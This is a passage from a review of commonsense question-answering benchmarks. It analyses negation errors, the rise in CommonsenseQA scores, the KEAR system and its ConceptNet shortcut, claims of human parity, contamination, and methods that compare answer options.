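Simple co-occurrence doesn't explain the results. A model that always chose the option appearing most often with the question's concept in a million Wikipedia articles would answer only 18.2% of questions correctly, slightly below chance. Cui and colleagues conclude that BERT can learn to use relevant commonsense cues instead of superficial patterns.

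The evidence suggests that BERT has some relevant knowledge, but it could also be using artefacts. Counts of concept pairs would not detect a writer's habit that involves other words in the question. Cui and colleagues suggest that the links account for only part of the knowledge that helps BERT.

### Is negation a special weakness?

Ma and colleagues found that models were least accurate on antonym questions. They suggest that this is because many of these questions contain negations, which models still cannot handle. They did not test this explanation separately, and some antonym questions contain no negation. For example, one asks what kind of trip might make up for a very bad flight, and the answer is first class.

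*JointLK* reports a more direct test on 133 development questions with words such as "no", "never" or "can't". The JointLK model, which combines RoBERTa with ConceptNet, scored 75.2% on these questions and 78.4% on the whole development set. QA-GNN, an earlier model of the same kind, scored 72.2% and 77.0%. With so few questions, gaps of three to five points could easily be due to chance. JointLK's three-point lead over QA-GNN on the negation questions, which its developers see as a sign of strength in negation, amounts to four questions. Negation was therefore at most a small problem for these fine-tuned models, and BERT's low score on its seven questions may have been bad luck.

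Larger models that haven't been fine-tuned on such questions can do much worse. In *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) took questions from CommonsenseQA, had GPT-4o-mini write new right and wrong answers, and joined the answers in pairs to give each question four options. One question asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. A correct answer with AND is "local events AND social venues", and one with NEITHER/NOR is "NEITHER quiet retreats NOR empty parks".

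Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 72.2% on the original CommonsenseQA and 72.0% on AND, but 13.9% on NEITHER/NOR. Random guessing would not explain a score so far below the chance level of 25%. The model probably chose options that contained plausible answers, without accounting for the word "neither". Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 82.5 on AND and 39.6 on NEITHER/NOR. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 scored 13.4 on NEITHER/NOR, which fell to 10.7 when it was given three solved examples.

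Some of the difficulty comes from the test itself. Few people asked where Sammy might go would name two places he wouldn't, as a NEITHER/NOR answer does. Human checkers found only 73.6% of the NEITHER/NOR labels accurate, and people answered seven of ten sampled questions correctly.

Fine-tuning raised the NEITHER/NOR scores to between 84.8 and 89.5. Junias and Pacheco take this as a sign that the task is learnable and that artefacts in the dataset didn't cause the earlier failures. That doesn't follow, because artefacts can also produce high scores after fine-tuning, as they did on SWAG. If more than a quarter of the labels are wrong, a model that scores nearly 90 against them has probably also learned some of GPT-4o-mini's habits.

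Other work from 2026 confirms that large models also have trouble with negation outside this format. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent open and closed models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Missing knowledge can't explain this kind of error, because the model clearly has the relevant fact. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that open models contain components that process negation correctly, but that attention in the later layers promotes simple shortcuts. Disabling that attention greatly improved accuracy on questions with negation.

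### Which other errors persist in larger models?

*SCoRE* (2025), a test that requires long chains of commonsense reasoning, reports that missing knowledge still leads large models to make mistakes about the properties of things, but mostly when those things are rare in text. The models also make reasoning errors, such as contradicting themselves or drawing a wrong conclusion from a single clue. Sometimes a model works out that one option is right and then gives another as its answer.

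Ambiguous questions also still cause errors. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) examines errors on the paired answers from LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA by looking at how a model rates each answer before combining them. The model was sometimes confident about an answer that the dataset counts as wrong. These questions may have more than one reasonable interpretation, so the errors are not necessarily all failures of common sense.

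## How did the scores rise, and where do they stand now?

Between 2018 and 2023, the best score on CommonsenseQA's test set rose from 55.9% to 89.8%, so the share of wrong answers fell by about three-quarters. BERT's score in the table below comes from Talmor and colleagues. The others are leaderboard scores from *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) and *Distinguish Before Answer* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023).

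| System | Year | Looks up knowledge? | One model | Several models voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | 2018 | no | 55.9% | – |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | no | 72.1% | 72.5% |
| ALBERT | 2019 | no | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| T5 | 2019 | no | 78.1% | – |
| UnifiedQA | 2020 | no | 79.1% | – |
| DEKCOR | 2020 | yes | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| KEAR | 2021 | yes | 86.1% | 89.4% |
| CPACE | 2023 | yes | 87.4% | 89.8% |
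| Five people voting | 2018 | – | – | 88.9% |

Chen and colleagues report 56.7% for BERT, which differs from the leaderboard score, perhaps because the leaderboard uses a slightly smaller release of the dataset. Having several models vote on each answer usually adds a few points because their individual errors partly cancel out, so the fairest comparisons are between scores in the same column.

Single-model scores rose by 31.5 points in total, and 23.2 of those points came from systems that did not retrieve outside information. Moving from BERT to RoBERTa raised the score by 16.2 points. The two models have the same design and differ mainly in their pretraining, so weak pretraining was a large part of why early scores were low.

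Talmor and colleagues had considered raising the score by collecting more questions. After training BERT-large on different amounts of data, they estimated that it would reach roughly 75% on the development set with 100,000 questions, about ten times as many as they had. At 33 cents a question, the extra data would have cost about $30,000. RoBERTa-large, about the same size as BERT-large, reached 76.7% with the existing 9,741 training questions. The forecast may still have been right about BERT, but better pretraining made the extra questions unnecessary for reaching that score.

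### A plateau at 81% to 85%

After RoBERTa, progress from pretraining slowed. Xu and colleagues compared nine models on the development set, all fine-tuned without added knowledge, though they took T5's score from another paper.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 73.0% |
| ELECTRA-base | 110 million | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 76.7% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 235 million | 81.2% |
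| ELECTRA-large | 335 million | 81.3% |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 900 million | 82.9% |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 83.5% |
| DeBERTa-xxlarge | 1.5 billion | 83.8% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 418 million | 84.6% |

The six best models are within 3.4 points of one another. With 1,221 questions, each score has a margin of error of about two points, so models next to each other in the table are hard to rank. The ranking has little to do with size: T5-11B has 26 times as many parameters as DeBERTaV3-large but scored a point lower, and GPT-3, by far the largest, came last.

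Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation, and they list model limits, noise and artefacts among its possible causes. KEAR later scored 91.2% on the same questions with a single model, so the earlier scores had not reached the test's ceiling. At most, they had reached a ceiling for models of this kind working from only the question and the options.

Models score lower on the hidden test set than on the development set. RoBERTa's score fell from 76.7% to 72.1%, T5's from 83.5% to 78.1% and ALBERT's from 81.2% to 73.5%. Different teams trained some of these models, so the gaps are approximate. Part of the difference is probably because researchers keep the training run that does best on the development set. The development questions may also be a little easier, which would affect every model alike. *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used a substitute test set made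 from official training questions, and RoBERTa scored 4.4 points lower on it than on the development set.

### What KEAR adds

Xu and colleagues, at Microsoft, tried to get past the plateau by giving the model more to read. Their system is called KEAR, short for "Knowledgeable External Attention for commonsense Reasoning". In spite of the name, it leaves the encoder's design unchanged and simply adds text to the input. For each option, it looks up three things:

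- **A fact from ConceptNet.** If ConceptNet links the question's source concept directly to the option, KEAR uses that triple. If not, it uses another triple that starts from the option, which may have nothing to do with the question.
- **Two dictionary definitions.** KEAR takes the first Wiktionary entry for the source concept and the first for the option.
- **Ten similar training questions, with their correct answers.** A standard search method finds them by looking for shared words.

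KEAR adds this text after the question and the option, and the encoder turns the combined input into one score. The softmax then works as before. Because KEAR still scores each option independently, its results show that a system can get well past 85% on the development set without comparing the options.

The rule for choosing a substitute triple matters later on. *Fusing Context Into Knowledge Graph for Commonsense Question Answering* (2020), which introduced DEKCOR, uses the same one. If an option has N triples in ConceptNet, and N_r of them have the relation r, a triple with that relation and a ConceptNet weight of w gets the score

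w × N / N_r

The rule selects the triple with the highest score. Suppose an option has ten triples, five of them with the relation AtLocation. An AtLocation triple with a weight of 2 scores 2 × 10 / 5 = 4. If only one triple has the relation UsedFor, it scores 10 even with a weight of 1. The rule favours rare relations, presumably because they are more informative, but it doesn't measure the triple's relevance to the question.

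The next table shows development-set accuracy with each source on its own and with all three together.

| Encoder | Nothing added | ConceptNet | Dictionary | Training questions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 82.1% | 85.2% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 88.7% |
| DeBERTa-xxlarge | 83.8% | 86.4% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 90.8% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 84.6% | 86.7% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 91.2% |

ELECTRA starts at 82.1% here instead of 81.3% because Xu and colleagues also trained it to give stable answers when its input changes very slightly. For the two DeBERTa models, the dictionary alone made almost no difference, while ConceptNet and the training questions each added two to three points. DeBERTa also gained more from the three sources together than the sum of their separate gains. For DeBERTaV3-large, the combined gain was 6.6 points, compared with a sum of 5.1.

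The training questions supply more than knowledge, so these results don't establish that the models lacked it. DeBERTaV3-large reached 87.1% when Xu and colleagues searched 17 datasets, including SWAG, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and 87.0% when they searched only CommonsenseQA's own training set. Questions by the same group of writers could therefore provide nearly all of the benefit.

Some of those questions are near-duplicates. One development question asks what treat a dog will enjoy, and the answer is "bone". For it, KEAR retrieves a training question that asks what dogs like to eat, with the answer "bones". Xu and colleagues prevented training questions from retrieving themselves, but a near-duplicate can still reveal the answer. A retrieved question may also come from the same writer, and Geva and colleagues had found that a few questions by a writer can help BERT a lot with that writer's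 other questions.

### The odd option out

ConceptNet may help systems in a way that has little to do with common sense. Four of the five answer options are linked to the source concept in ConceptNet, but the distractor that the worker made up often isn't, and it is never correct. A system that looks up all five options can learn to reject it. Because of this shortcut, TAU NLP marks systems that use ConceptNet on its leaderboard.

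KEAR can learn to give lower scores to options with no direct link to the source concept, even though it scores each option independently. When there is no direct link, KEAR adds a substitute triple, which usually won't mention the source concept. The encoder can detect this from that option's input alone, and the fine-tuning data include thousands of questions in which such an option is almost always wrong.

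Xu and colleagues give two examples of questions that DeBERTa got wrong and KEAR got right, and both fit this pattern. One asks what has a surface with many sides. The options are tetrahedron, object, geometry problem, lake and triangle. ConceptNet lists the first four as places where a surface is found, but not the triangle. Xu and colleagues write that the graph helps to rule out the triangle because a triangle has no surface. But the graph only lacks a link between the two, and its links support a lake as strongly as a tetrahedron.

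The other example is the question about the dog's treat. ConceptNet lists being petted, affection, a bone and lots of attention as things a dog desires, but not the remaining option, salad. Xu and colleagues again say that the graph rules out salad because dogs don't desire it. That is a reasonable belief about dogs, but ConceptNet would also lack a link for almost any other option a worker made up.

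By a rough estimate, this shortcut could raise DeBERTaV3-large's score by at most 3.9 points. Without added knowledge, the model got 15.4% of the development questions wrong. If it chose each of the four distractors equally often, it chose the worker's own distractor in about 3.9% of all questions. Removing that option would add the full 3.9 points only if the model's next choice were always correct. ConceptNet added 2.1 points, so the shortcut could explain all of that gain. It could hardly explain KEAR's full gain of 6.6 points unless the model chose the workers' own distractors unusually often.

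### Attempts to separate the shortcut from knowledge

Other systems, designed to reason over chains of facts, combine RoBERTa with a graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph such as ConceptNet. Wang and colleagues pruned three of these systems, removing the parts each network could do without. The vectors that represented each concept's meaning were dispensable, but the parts that encoded the type of each link were much harder to remove.

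They then replaced the whole graph network with a count of each type of link in each option's part of ConceptNet. A very small network turned these counts into a number, which they added to RoBERTa's score. They also built the Graph Soft Counter, which learns how much each type of link should count. It has about 3,000 trainable parameters, while the graph network in QA-GNN has 2.8 million.

| Added to RoBERTa-large | Accuracy on the substitute test set |
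|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.7% |
| KagNet | 69.0% |
| MHGRN | 71.1% |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% |
| Count of direct links | 73.6% |
| Count that includes two-step links | 74.1% |
| Graph Soft Counter | 74.5% |

Counting direct links added 4.9 points, as much as the best of the elaborate networks did. The Graph Soft Counter also worked best when it used only the concepts mentioned in the question and the option, without intermediate ones. Both results would be expected if the main benefit came from spotting the option that has no link, which a counter can do without any information about what the concepts mean.

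The Graph Soft Counter also raised RoBERTa's accuracy on OpenBookQA, whose questions don't come from ConceptNet, from 64.8% to 70.3%. The result is noisy, since that test has only 500 questions and RoBERTa's own score varied by more than two points between runs. Still, it suggests that links carry some real information, because a right answer tends to have more to do with the question than a wrong one. The 4.9-point gain on CommonsenseQA therefore probably comes partly from this information and partly from the shortcut.

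Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2021), in *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet*, provide a useful control, although they were studying a different question. They compared ConceptNet with a graph of word associations, built by asking more than 90,000 people what a word such as "camping" brought to mind. This graph was not used to make CommonsenseQA, so it should be much less useful than ConceptNet for spotting the worker's distractor. They added each graph to ALBERT in two ways, one of which follows paths between the concepts.

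| Model | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT alone | 73.8% | 63.5% |
| With paths from ConceptNet | 75.6% | 64.7% |
| With paths from word associations | 74.4% | 66.4% |

ConceptNet did better on CommonsenseQA, which was built from it, and word associations did better on the other test, as we would expect from the shortcut. With word associations, which are independent of CommonsenseQA, the gain on that test was about two-thirds smaller than with ConceptNet. But Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the graphs, and the two scored the same on CommonsenseQA with the other method, which ignores paths. ConceptNet could also have done better because it covers the dataset's concepts more fully.

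They also found that ConceptNet helped more when they merged its 17 relation types into seven or even one. Whether two concepts are linked seems to matter more for the model's performance than how they are linked. This is again consistent with the model using the shortcut, but also with it using ordinary relatedness between concepts.

A more direct test would be to delete the worker's distractor from every question and measure how much of ConceptNet's benefit remains. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues did this. From the evidence above, the effect could account for anywhere from almost none to all of the two or three points ConceptNet adds in KEAR.

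### Did KEAR reach human parity?

KEAR scored 89.4%, half a point above the human score of 88.9%, a difference of about six questions on the 1,140-question test. The human score comes from only 100 questions, so its margin of error is about six points either way, compared with about two for KEAR. Taking both margins into account, KEAR's true score could be anywhere from six points below the human score to seven points above it.

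By the same calculation, DEKCOR's 83.3% was not clearly below the human score either, so models may have matched humans in this weak sense a year before anyone announced it. CPACE, which writes out how the options differ before it answers, scores 0.9 points above humans and answers only about five more questions correctly than KEAR.

The 88.9% figure is also slightly odd, because a majority vote on 100 questions should give a whole percentage. One question may have dropped out, since 88 out of 99 is 88.9%, but Talmor and colleagues don't explain the figure. They mention that they set no qualification test for the people who answered, so careful readers might have scored higher.

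The comparison has other weaknesses. The people had no training on the dataset, while KEAR had 9,741 training questions by largely the same writers as the test questions and could look up similar ones as it answered. It also had access to ConceptNet, which may have given it a shortcut. The claim of parity is still plausible if it means only that KEAR agrees with the answer key about as often as a group of five people does, whether or not they answer in the same way.

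Voting helped both the human and model scores. KEAR's best score comes from a vote of 39 models, while a single KEAR model scored 86.1%. Talmor and colleagues report no accuracy for individual people, so there is no human figure to compare with the single-model score. Voting helps models because they are less consistent than one would expect from their scores. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, two training runs of the same Graph Soft Counter were both right on only 69% of questions, although that type of model averages about 74%.

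Xu and colleagues trained 48 models, using four encoders with 12 random starting points each, and ranked them by development-set score. They kept the top 39 because that number gave the most accurate vote on the development set. The vote scored 93.4% on that set but 89.4% on the test set. The development score is too high because they used the same questions to choose the models and to score them, a problem the test score doesn't have. The single model's score fell by about as much, from 91.2% to 86.1%, so the choice of 39 probably accounts for little of the drop.

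### Scores in 2026

Whether CommonsenseQA is saturated depends on which systems one compares. In 2023, the five best voting systems in the two leaderboard tables scored between 80.9% and 89.8%. For that gap, the saturation measure proposed by Akhtar and colleagues is about 0.34, at the low end of their "moderate" range. CPACE and KEAR scored too close together to rank, but the others were well behind.

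*General Decision Models* (2026) gives more recent scores, based on samples of 200 questions per test. The table shows the three models with the highest averages from one group of eight.

| | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 72.0% | 95.5% | 88.0% |
| Second | 82.0% | 89.5% | 75.0% |
| Third | 78.0% | 79.0% | 70.0% |
| Human score | 88.9% | 95.6% | 94.0% |

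The best of these eight models matches the human score on HellaSwag and GPT-4's earlier score of 87.5% on WinoGrande. None of them is among the leading models of late 2026, so the best current scores are probably higher. The weakest models scored close to chance on all three tests, so the tests still separate weak models from strong ones.

The models rank differently on CommonsenseQA. The model with the highest average scored 72.0%, ten points below the model with the second-highest average, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance even with 200 questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same, 72.2%, without fine-tuning. DeBERTaV3-large, though far older than the model with the highest average, scored well above it after fine-tuning. One likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches a model the dataset's conventions, such as preferring "child's room" to "own home" for a toy car.

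Researchers still use the older tests, but mostly for smaller or specialised models. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, includes HellaSwag and WinoGrande among its general benchmarks. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) cites both. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, describe both tests as widely used and run them on 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They also use repaired versions, including WinoWhat, which paraphrases WinoGrande's questions, and GoldenSwag, which keeps about 1,500 of HellaSwag's roughly 10,000 validation questions.

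The tests now appear less in reports on the strongest models. The technical performance chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no section on any of the three. For reasoning, it covers harder tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and graduate-level science questions. TAU NLP has discontinued the leaderboard for CommonsenseQA's first release and lists a separate one for the later version.

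Age may be part of the reason. All three tests are more than five years old, and Akhtar and colleagues found that 54.5% of benchmarks of that age were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, though the trend is not statistically significant. Larger test sets tended to be less saturated, because a small lead is easier to detect with more questions. This favours HellaSwag, which has a larger test set than CommonsenseQA.

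### Have the models seen the questions?

Contamination, where a model's training data includes the questions it is tested on, can raise a score without any gain in ability. These benchmarks are vulnerable to it because researchers usually test models on the development questions, whose answers have been public for years. CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande hide their test answers, but this protects only scores from the hidden set.

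The general evidence for contamination is substantial. Akhtar and colleagues cite an analysis that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark examples, and a study in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions unusually well. Stanford HAI reports that critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark test data, which the company disputed. None of this evidence shows how much contamination has raised scores on CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag or WinoGrande.

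A hidden test set is not enough to keep a benchmark useful. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of the 60 they studied were private. They suggest that years of work on the same fixed test can make scores converge even if no questions leak.

The memorisation check by Balepur and colleagues is some evidence against contamination on HellaSwag. But it covered only four open models from 2024 or earlier, and it would not detect a model that had learned the text of the right ending instead of its letter.

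## Does comparing the answer options raise the score?

One explanation for the plateau in CommonsenseQA scores is that models lack comparative reasoning, which means judging an option by how it differs from the others. A model that scores each option independently can't use the differences between, say, a waterfall and a bridge to choose between them.

There is some support for the idea that comparing options raises the score. BERT made few mistakes when Talmor and colleagues used random distractors, so most of its errors involved options close to the answer, where a comparison should help most. People also compare options without being told to. In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) had ten people answer 100 questions from WinoGrande and PIQA and explain their choices. The explanations contrasted the two options for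 76% of the WinoGrande questions and 64% of those from PIQA. Comparing options also saves work, because only their differences matter. For example, someone choosing the sweeter of peanuts and raisins can ignore their size and temperature.

In its strongest form the hypothesis is false, because KEAR got past the plateau and reached the human score with independent scoring. A weaker claim could still be true, namely that comparison would raise the score of a model with the same knowledge and training. Researchers use "comparison" for three different things, which need separate tests:

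- Competition in the loss: the model scores each option alone, but the softmax ties the scores together during training.
- Joint reading: the model has access to all the options while it works out the score of each one.
- Written comparison: a model first writes a text about how the options differ, and the same model or another one uses this text to choose.

### What independent scoring cannot do

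When a model scores each answer option independently, an option's score does not depend on the other options. If the model scores "bedroom" above "house" for a question, it does so in every set of options that contains both. A third option can score highest, but it cannot reverse the order of those two.

Adding an answer option should sometimes reverse the order of two others. For example, a question might ask where a toy car is likely to be and offer bedroom and house. Both are true, and CommonsenseQA usually prefers the more specific answer, so bedroom is the better choice. If living room is added, it is as specific and as plausible as bedroom. Only one option can be right, so a sensible test-taker might switch to house, which covers both. The table uses invented scores to show what an independent scorer does.

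| Option | Score | Probability with two options | Probability with three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| bedroom | 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| house | 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| living room | 1.4 | – | 0.34 |

The model picks bedroom both times. To get both versions right, it would have to score bedroom above house and house above bedroom. Making the options compete in the training loss doesn't remove this limit, because the model still scores each option alone at test time. Having the model read the options together or compare them in writing does remove it.

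The limit matters less in practice than this example suggests. A benchmark normally presents each question with only one set of options, so some assignment of independent scores always gets every question right. Those scores are hard to learn because a model without the other options as input has to predict from the question alone how specific the answer should be.

Even "None of the above", which Huang and colleagues saw as a case for comparing the options, doesn't strictly require comparison. A model that scores each option independently could give that option a middling score and choose it whenever all the others score lower. This works if a given score means the same thing for every option, which is hard but possible to achieve.

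### Removing the competition between options

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether competition in the loss matters by training models without it. They turned each option into a separate yes-or-no question. The model produces two scores per option, one for "right" and one for "wrong", and a softmax over these two gives the probability q_i that option i is right. If k is the answer key, the loss is

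−log q_k − Σ_{i≠k} log(1 − q_i)

Suppose the model gives waterfall a probability of 0.8, bridge 0.6, valley 0.3, and pebble and mountain 0.1 each. These probabilities don't have to add up to one. The loss is 1.71, of which bridge contributes 0.92. Training lowers bridge's probability because 0.6 is too high for a wrong answer, and it would push equally hard whatever the other four options were, whereas with the usual loss the push on each option depends on all five scores. At test time, the model picks the option with the highest probability of being right.

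Ghosal and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large both ways, five times each. The table shows average accuracy on the development sets of eight tests. CICERO v1 has questions about dialogues. The similarity column measures how close the right and wrong options are in meaning, from 0 to 100.

| Test | Similarity | RoBERTa, competition | RoBERTa, no competition | DeBERTa, competition | DeBERTa, no competition |
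|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 29.2 | 78.2% | 76.5% | 80.8% | 80.3% |
| SWAG | 30.5 | 89.2% | 89.5% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 30.8 | 73.6% | 75.3% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| CosmosQA | 35.3 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 86.1% | 86.4% |
| aNLI | 46.0 | 85.3% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| HellaSwag | 47.0 | 83.9% | 84.5% | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| CICERO v1 | 74.1 | 80.3% | 77.5% | 86.6% | 84.5% |
| PIQA | 82.5 | 78.9% | 76.7% | 87.8% | 86.1% |

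Removing the competition between answer options from the loss raised RoBERTa's score on CommonsenseQA by 1.7 points and lowered DeBERTa's by 0.4. This is strong evidence that models don't need that competition to do well on this test.

PIQA gave the opposite result. The two solutions to a PIQA question often share nearly all their words. For example, the right way to separate an egg yolk with a water bottle is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release. The wrong solution is to press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that the softmax captures such small differences better. The mathematics supports this, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the usual loss, so whatever the two solutions share cancels out. When the model classifies each solution separately, it also has to learn whether that solution is good enough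 by itself. DeBERTa classified both solutions as right in 25.6% of PIQA questions and both as wrong in 19.4%.

Similarity between the options doesn't fully explain when comparing them helps, because comparison also helped on Social IQa, whose options are among the least alike. Ghosal and colleagues think that complex social situations make direct comparison more useful, but they did not test this. Their evidence that similarity matters comes mainly from two benchmarks, PIQA and CICERO v1.

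Their results also show that ranking options is much easier than judging them one by one. On CommonsenseQA, the DeBERTa model without competition labelled all five options correctly in only 52.7% of questions, but it ranked the correct answer first in 83.3%. Picking the highest score is itself a simple comparison, and it gives the correct answer on many questions where at least one of the separate judgements is wrong.

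### Reading the options together

The best-known design for joint reading is the Option Comparison Network by Ran, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Option Comparison Network for Multiple-choice Reading Comprehension*. They built it for RACE, a set of four-option questions about short articles, taken from English exams for middle and high school students. The network works as follows:

1. BERT encodes the article, the question and one option together, and does this once for each option. The network keeps a vector for every word instead of one summary vector.
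2. For each word in an option, an attention mechanism finds the related words in another option. The network then computes the difference and the product of the two vectors. It repeats this for every other option.
3. A gate controls how much of this information enters the option's own vectors.
4. The network matches the new vectors against the article again and produces a score for the option.

In one RACE question, a visitor to a chocolate factory answers the guide with delight. Two of the options are that the writer no longer wanted to visit the factory and that the writer couldn't wait to. A reader who compares them knows to check the article for how the writer felt about the visit. CommonsenseQA has no article to search, so this benefit may not carry over.

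The Option Comparison Network raised the smaller BERT's score from 65.2% to 66.8% and the larger BERT's from 71.0% to 71.7%. But the network also rereads the article, which could raise the score without any comparison. When Ran and colleagues removed only the comparison, the smaller model's score fell to 66.1%, so comparison accounts for 0.7 points of the 1.6-point gain.

Ma and colleagues used this design on CommonsenseQA and scored 64.1% before adding ConceptNet. They argue that encoding the options independently goes against how people solve such questions, but they report no score for the same BERT without comparison. The nearest substitute is a pair of models further pretrained on Open Mind Common Sense, the collection of sentences behind ConceptNet. The option-comparing model scored 65.2%, while a BERT model from the leaderboard scored 68.8%. This result isn't evidence that comparison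 helped, though it doesn't prove that comparison did harm, because different teams trained the two models. On DREAM, a test about dialogues, the option-comparing model beat BERT by three points, which Ma and colleagues attribute partly to comparison and partly to a newer version of BERT.

*DCMN+* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes another model for RACE. The model matches the article, question and option with one another in both directions, selects the most relevant sentences of the article, and mixes information from the other options into each option. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that earlier attempts to compare options word by word brought very limited gains. The complete model beat the plain encoders by 2.5 to 3.6 points, but most of that gain came from the matching and the sentence selection.

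Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiating Choices via Commonality for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested a different idea on CommonsenseQA. Their model, DCQA, subtracts what the options have in common. One of their examples asks which gas is the primary reason for the greenhouse effect, and the options are oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, helium and argon. All five are gases, so the word "gas" in the question does not help in choosing. DCQA uses attention between every pair of options to represent what they share. It then subtracts the parts of the question that relate to this shared content from the parts that relate to each option. Ideally, this gives more weight to the words "greenhouse effect" and "primary reason".

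All three studies include a version of the model without the part that compares options, and comparing it with the complete model gives the cleanest estimate of what joint reading adds. For Zhang and colleagues and for Deng and colleagues, the table uses the complete models.

| Study | Test | Encoder | Without comparison | With comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran and colleagues | RACE | BERT, smaller | 66.1% | 66.8% | 0.7 |
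| Zhang and colleagues | RACE | BERT, smaller | 66.6% | 67.4% | 0.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | RACE | BERT, larger | 74.6% | 75.4% | 0.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | RACE | XLNet, larger | 82.1% | 82.6% | 0.5 |
| Deng and colleagues | CommonsenseQA | T5-base | 62.1% | 62.4% | 0.3 |
| Deng and colleagues | CommonsenseQA | T5-large | 72.1% | 73.1% | 1.0 |

Scores are higher with the comparison in every case, but the gains are small. On CommonsenseQA, one point is about 12 questions. Removing the comparison also removes trainable parameters, so some of the gain may come from the slightly larger network.

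Deng and colleagues also report a result that suggests joint reading isn't enough by itself for a model to make good use of the options. Their simplest baseline, a T5 model that receives the question and all five options in one text and outputs the label of its choice, scored 70.5% on CommonsenseQA with T5-large. GenMC, a system built on T5 that first generates a clue from the question without using the options, scored 72.4%, and DCQA scored 73.1%. With T5-base, GenMC came first with 62.9%, half a point ahead of DCQA. GenMC and DCQA also have extra components that the baseline lacks, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of joint reading as well as the ones in the table.

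### Showing a large model all the options

A large language model can read the options jointly without a special network, because the prompt can list them all. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) compares this with the older method of scoring the text of each option separately. It reports that listing the options generally made OpenAI's Codex model much more accurate and produced new best results on nine datasets.

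The method works well only for models that can connect each option with its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) illustrates this with a question about the colour of corn. The model has to work out that the answer is yellow and then that yellow is option A. Models vary greatly in this ability, known as symbol binding, and a model without it can fail even when it knows the answer.

The gain from listing the options may come from a change in scoring rather than from comparing them. A model that answers with a letter isn't scored on the probability of the option's wording, so long or unusual options are no longer at a disadvantage. Such scoring details made a large difference in the experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues. Because listing the options both removes this disadvantage and allows comparison, the accuracy gain can't show how much each contributes.

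Reading the options together can also expose artefacts that no single option reveals, such as a distractor that doesn't fit with the other four. If a model exploits these artefacts, its higher score would be a worse measure of common sense. Raman and colleagues found that large models gain more from seeing the options before they reason than lucky guesses would explain, which is a warning that this may be happening.

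Prompts now commonly list all the answer options together. *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected* (2026), for example, describes two prompts that score each candidate separately and one that shows all five, and uses the one that shows all five for its experiments. On CommonsenseQA, several large models tested this way without fine-tuning score below the fine-tuned DeBERTaV3, which reads one option at a time. This suggests that a lack of joint reading is not the main cause of low scores.

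### Writing out the differences

Paranjape and colleagues had a language model, T5, write out how the two answer options differ. They collected sentence patterns that people use to compare things, such as "P are … while Q are …", and replaced P and Q with the two options. T5 was given the question and the pattern and filled in the gaps, for example with "peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet". GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, then scored each option together with the completed sentences.

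The main baseline in their experiments was self-talk, in which a model generates general questions, such as "What are the properties of gold?", and then answers them. Self-talk is a useful control because it also adds text but doesn't contrast the options.

| Text added for GPT-2 XL | WinoGrande, untrained | WinoGrande, fine-tuned | PIQA, untrained | PIQA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% | 80.1% |
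| Self-talk by GPT-2 XL | 55.1% | 78.4% | 69.5% | 82.3% |
| Contrast by T5-large | 59.2% | 79.1% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| Contrast by T5-11B | 60.3% | 79.6% | 73.4% | 83.9% |

T5-large has about half as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, so size is unlikely to explain its lead over self-talk. That lead is 3 to 4 points without fine-tuning and about 1 point with it. On PIQA without fine-tuning, T5-large's contrasts add 9.9 points and self-talk adds 6.9, so most of the benefit there doesn't depend on contrast.

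Paranjape and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL used the contrasts by swapping the two options in each explanation, so that raisins were described as salty and peanuts as sweet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 4.4 points with T5-large's explanations. GPT-2 XL therefore used the contrasts for some questions but ignored them for most.

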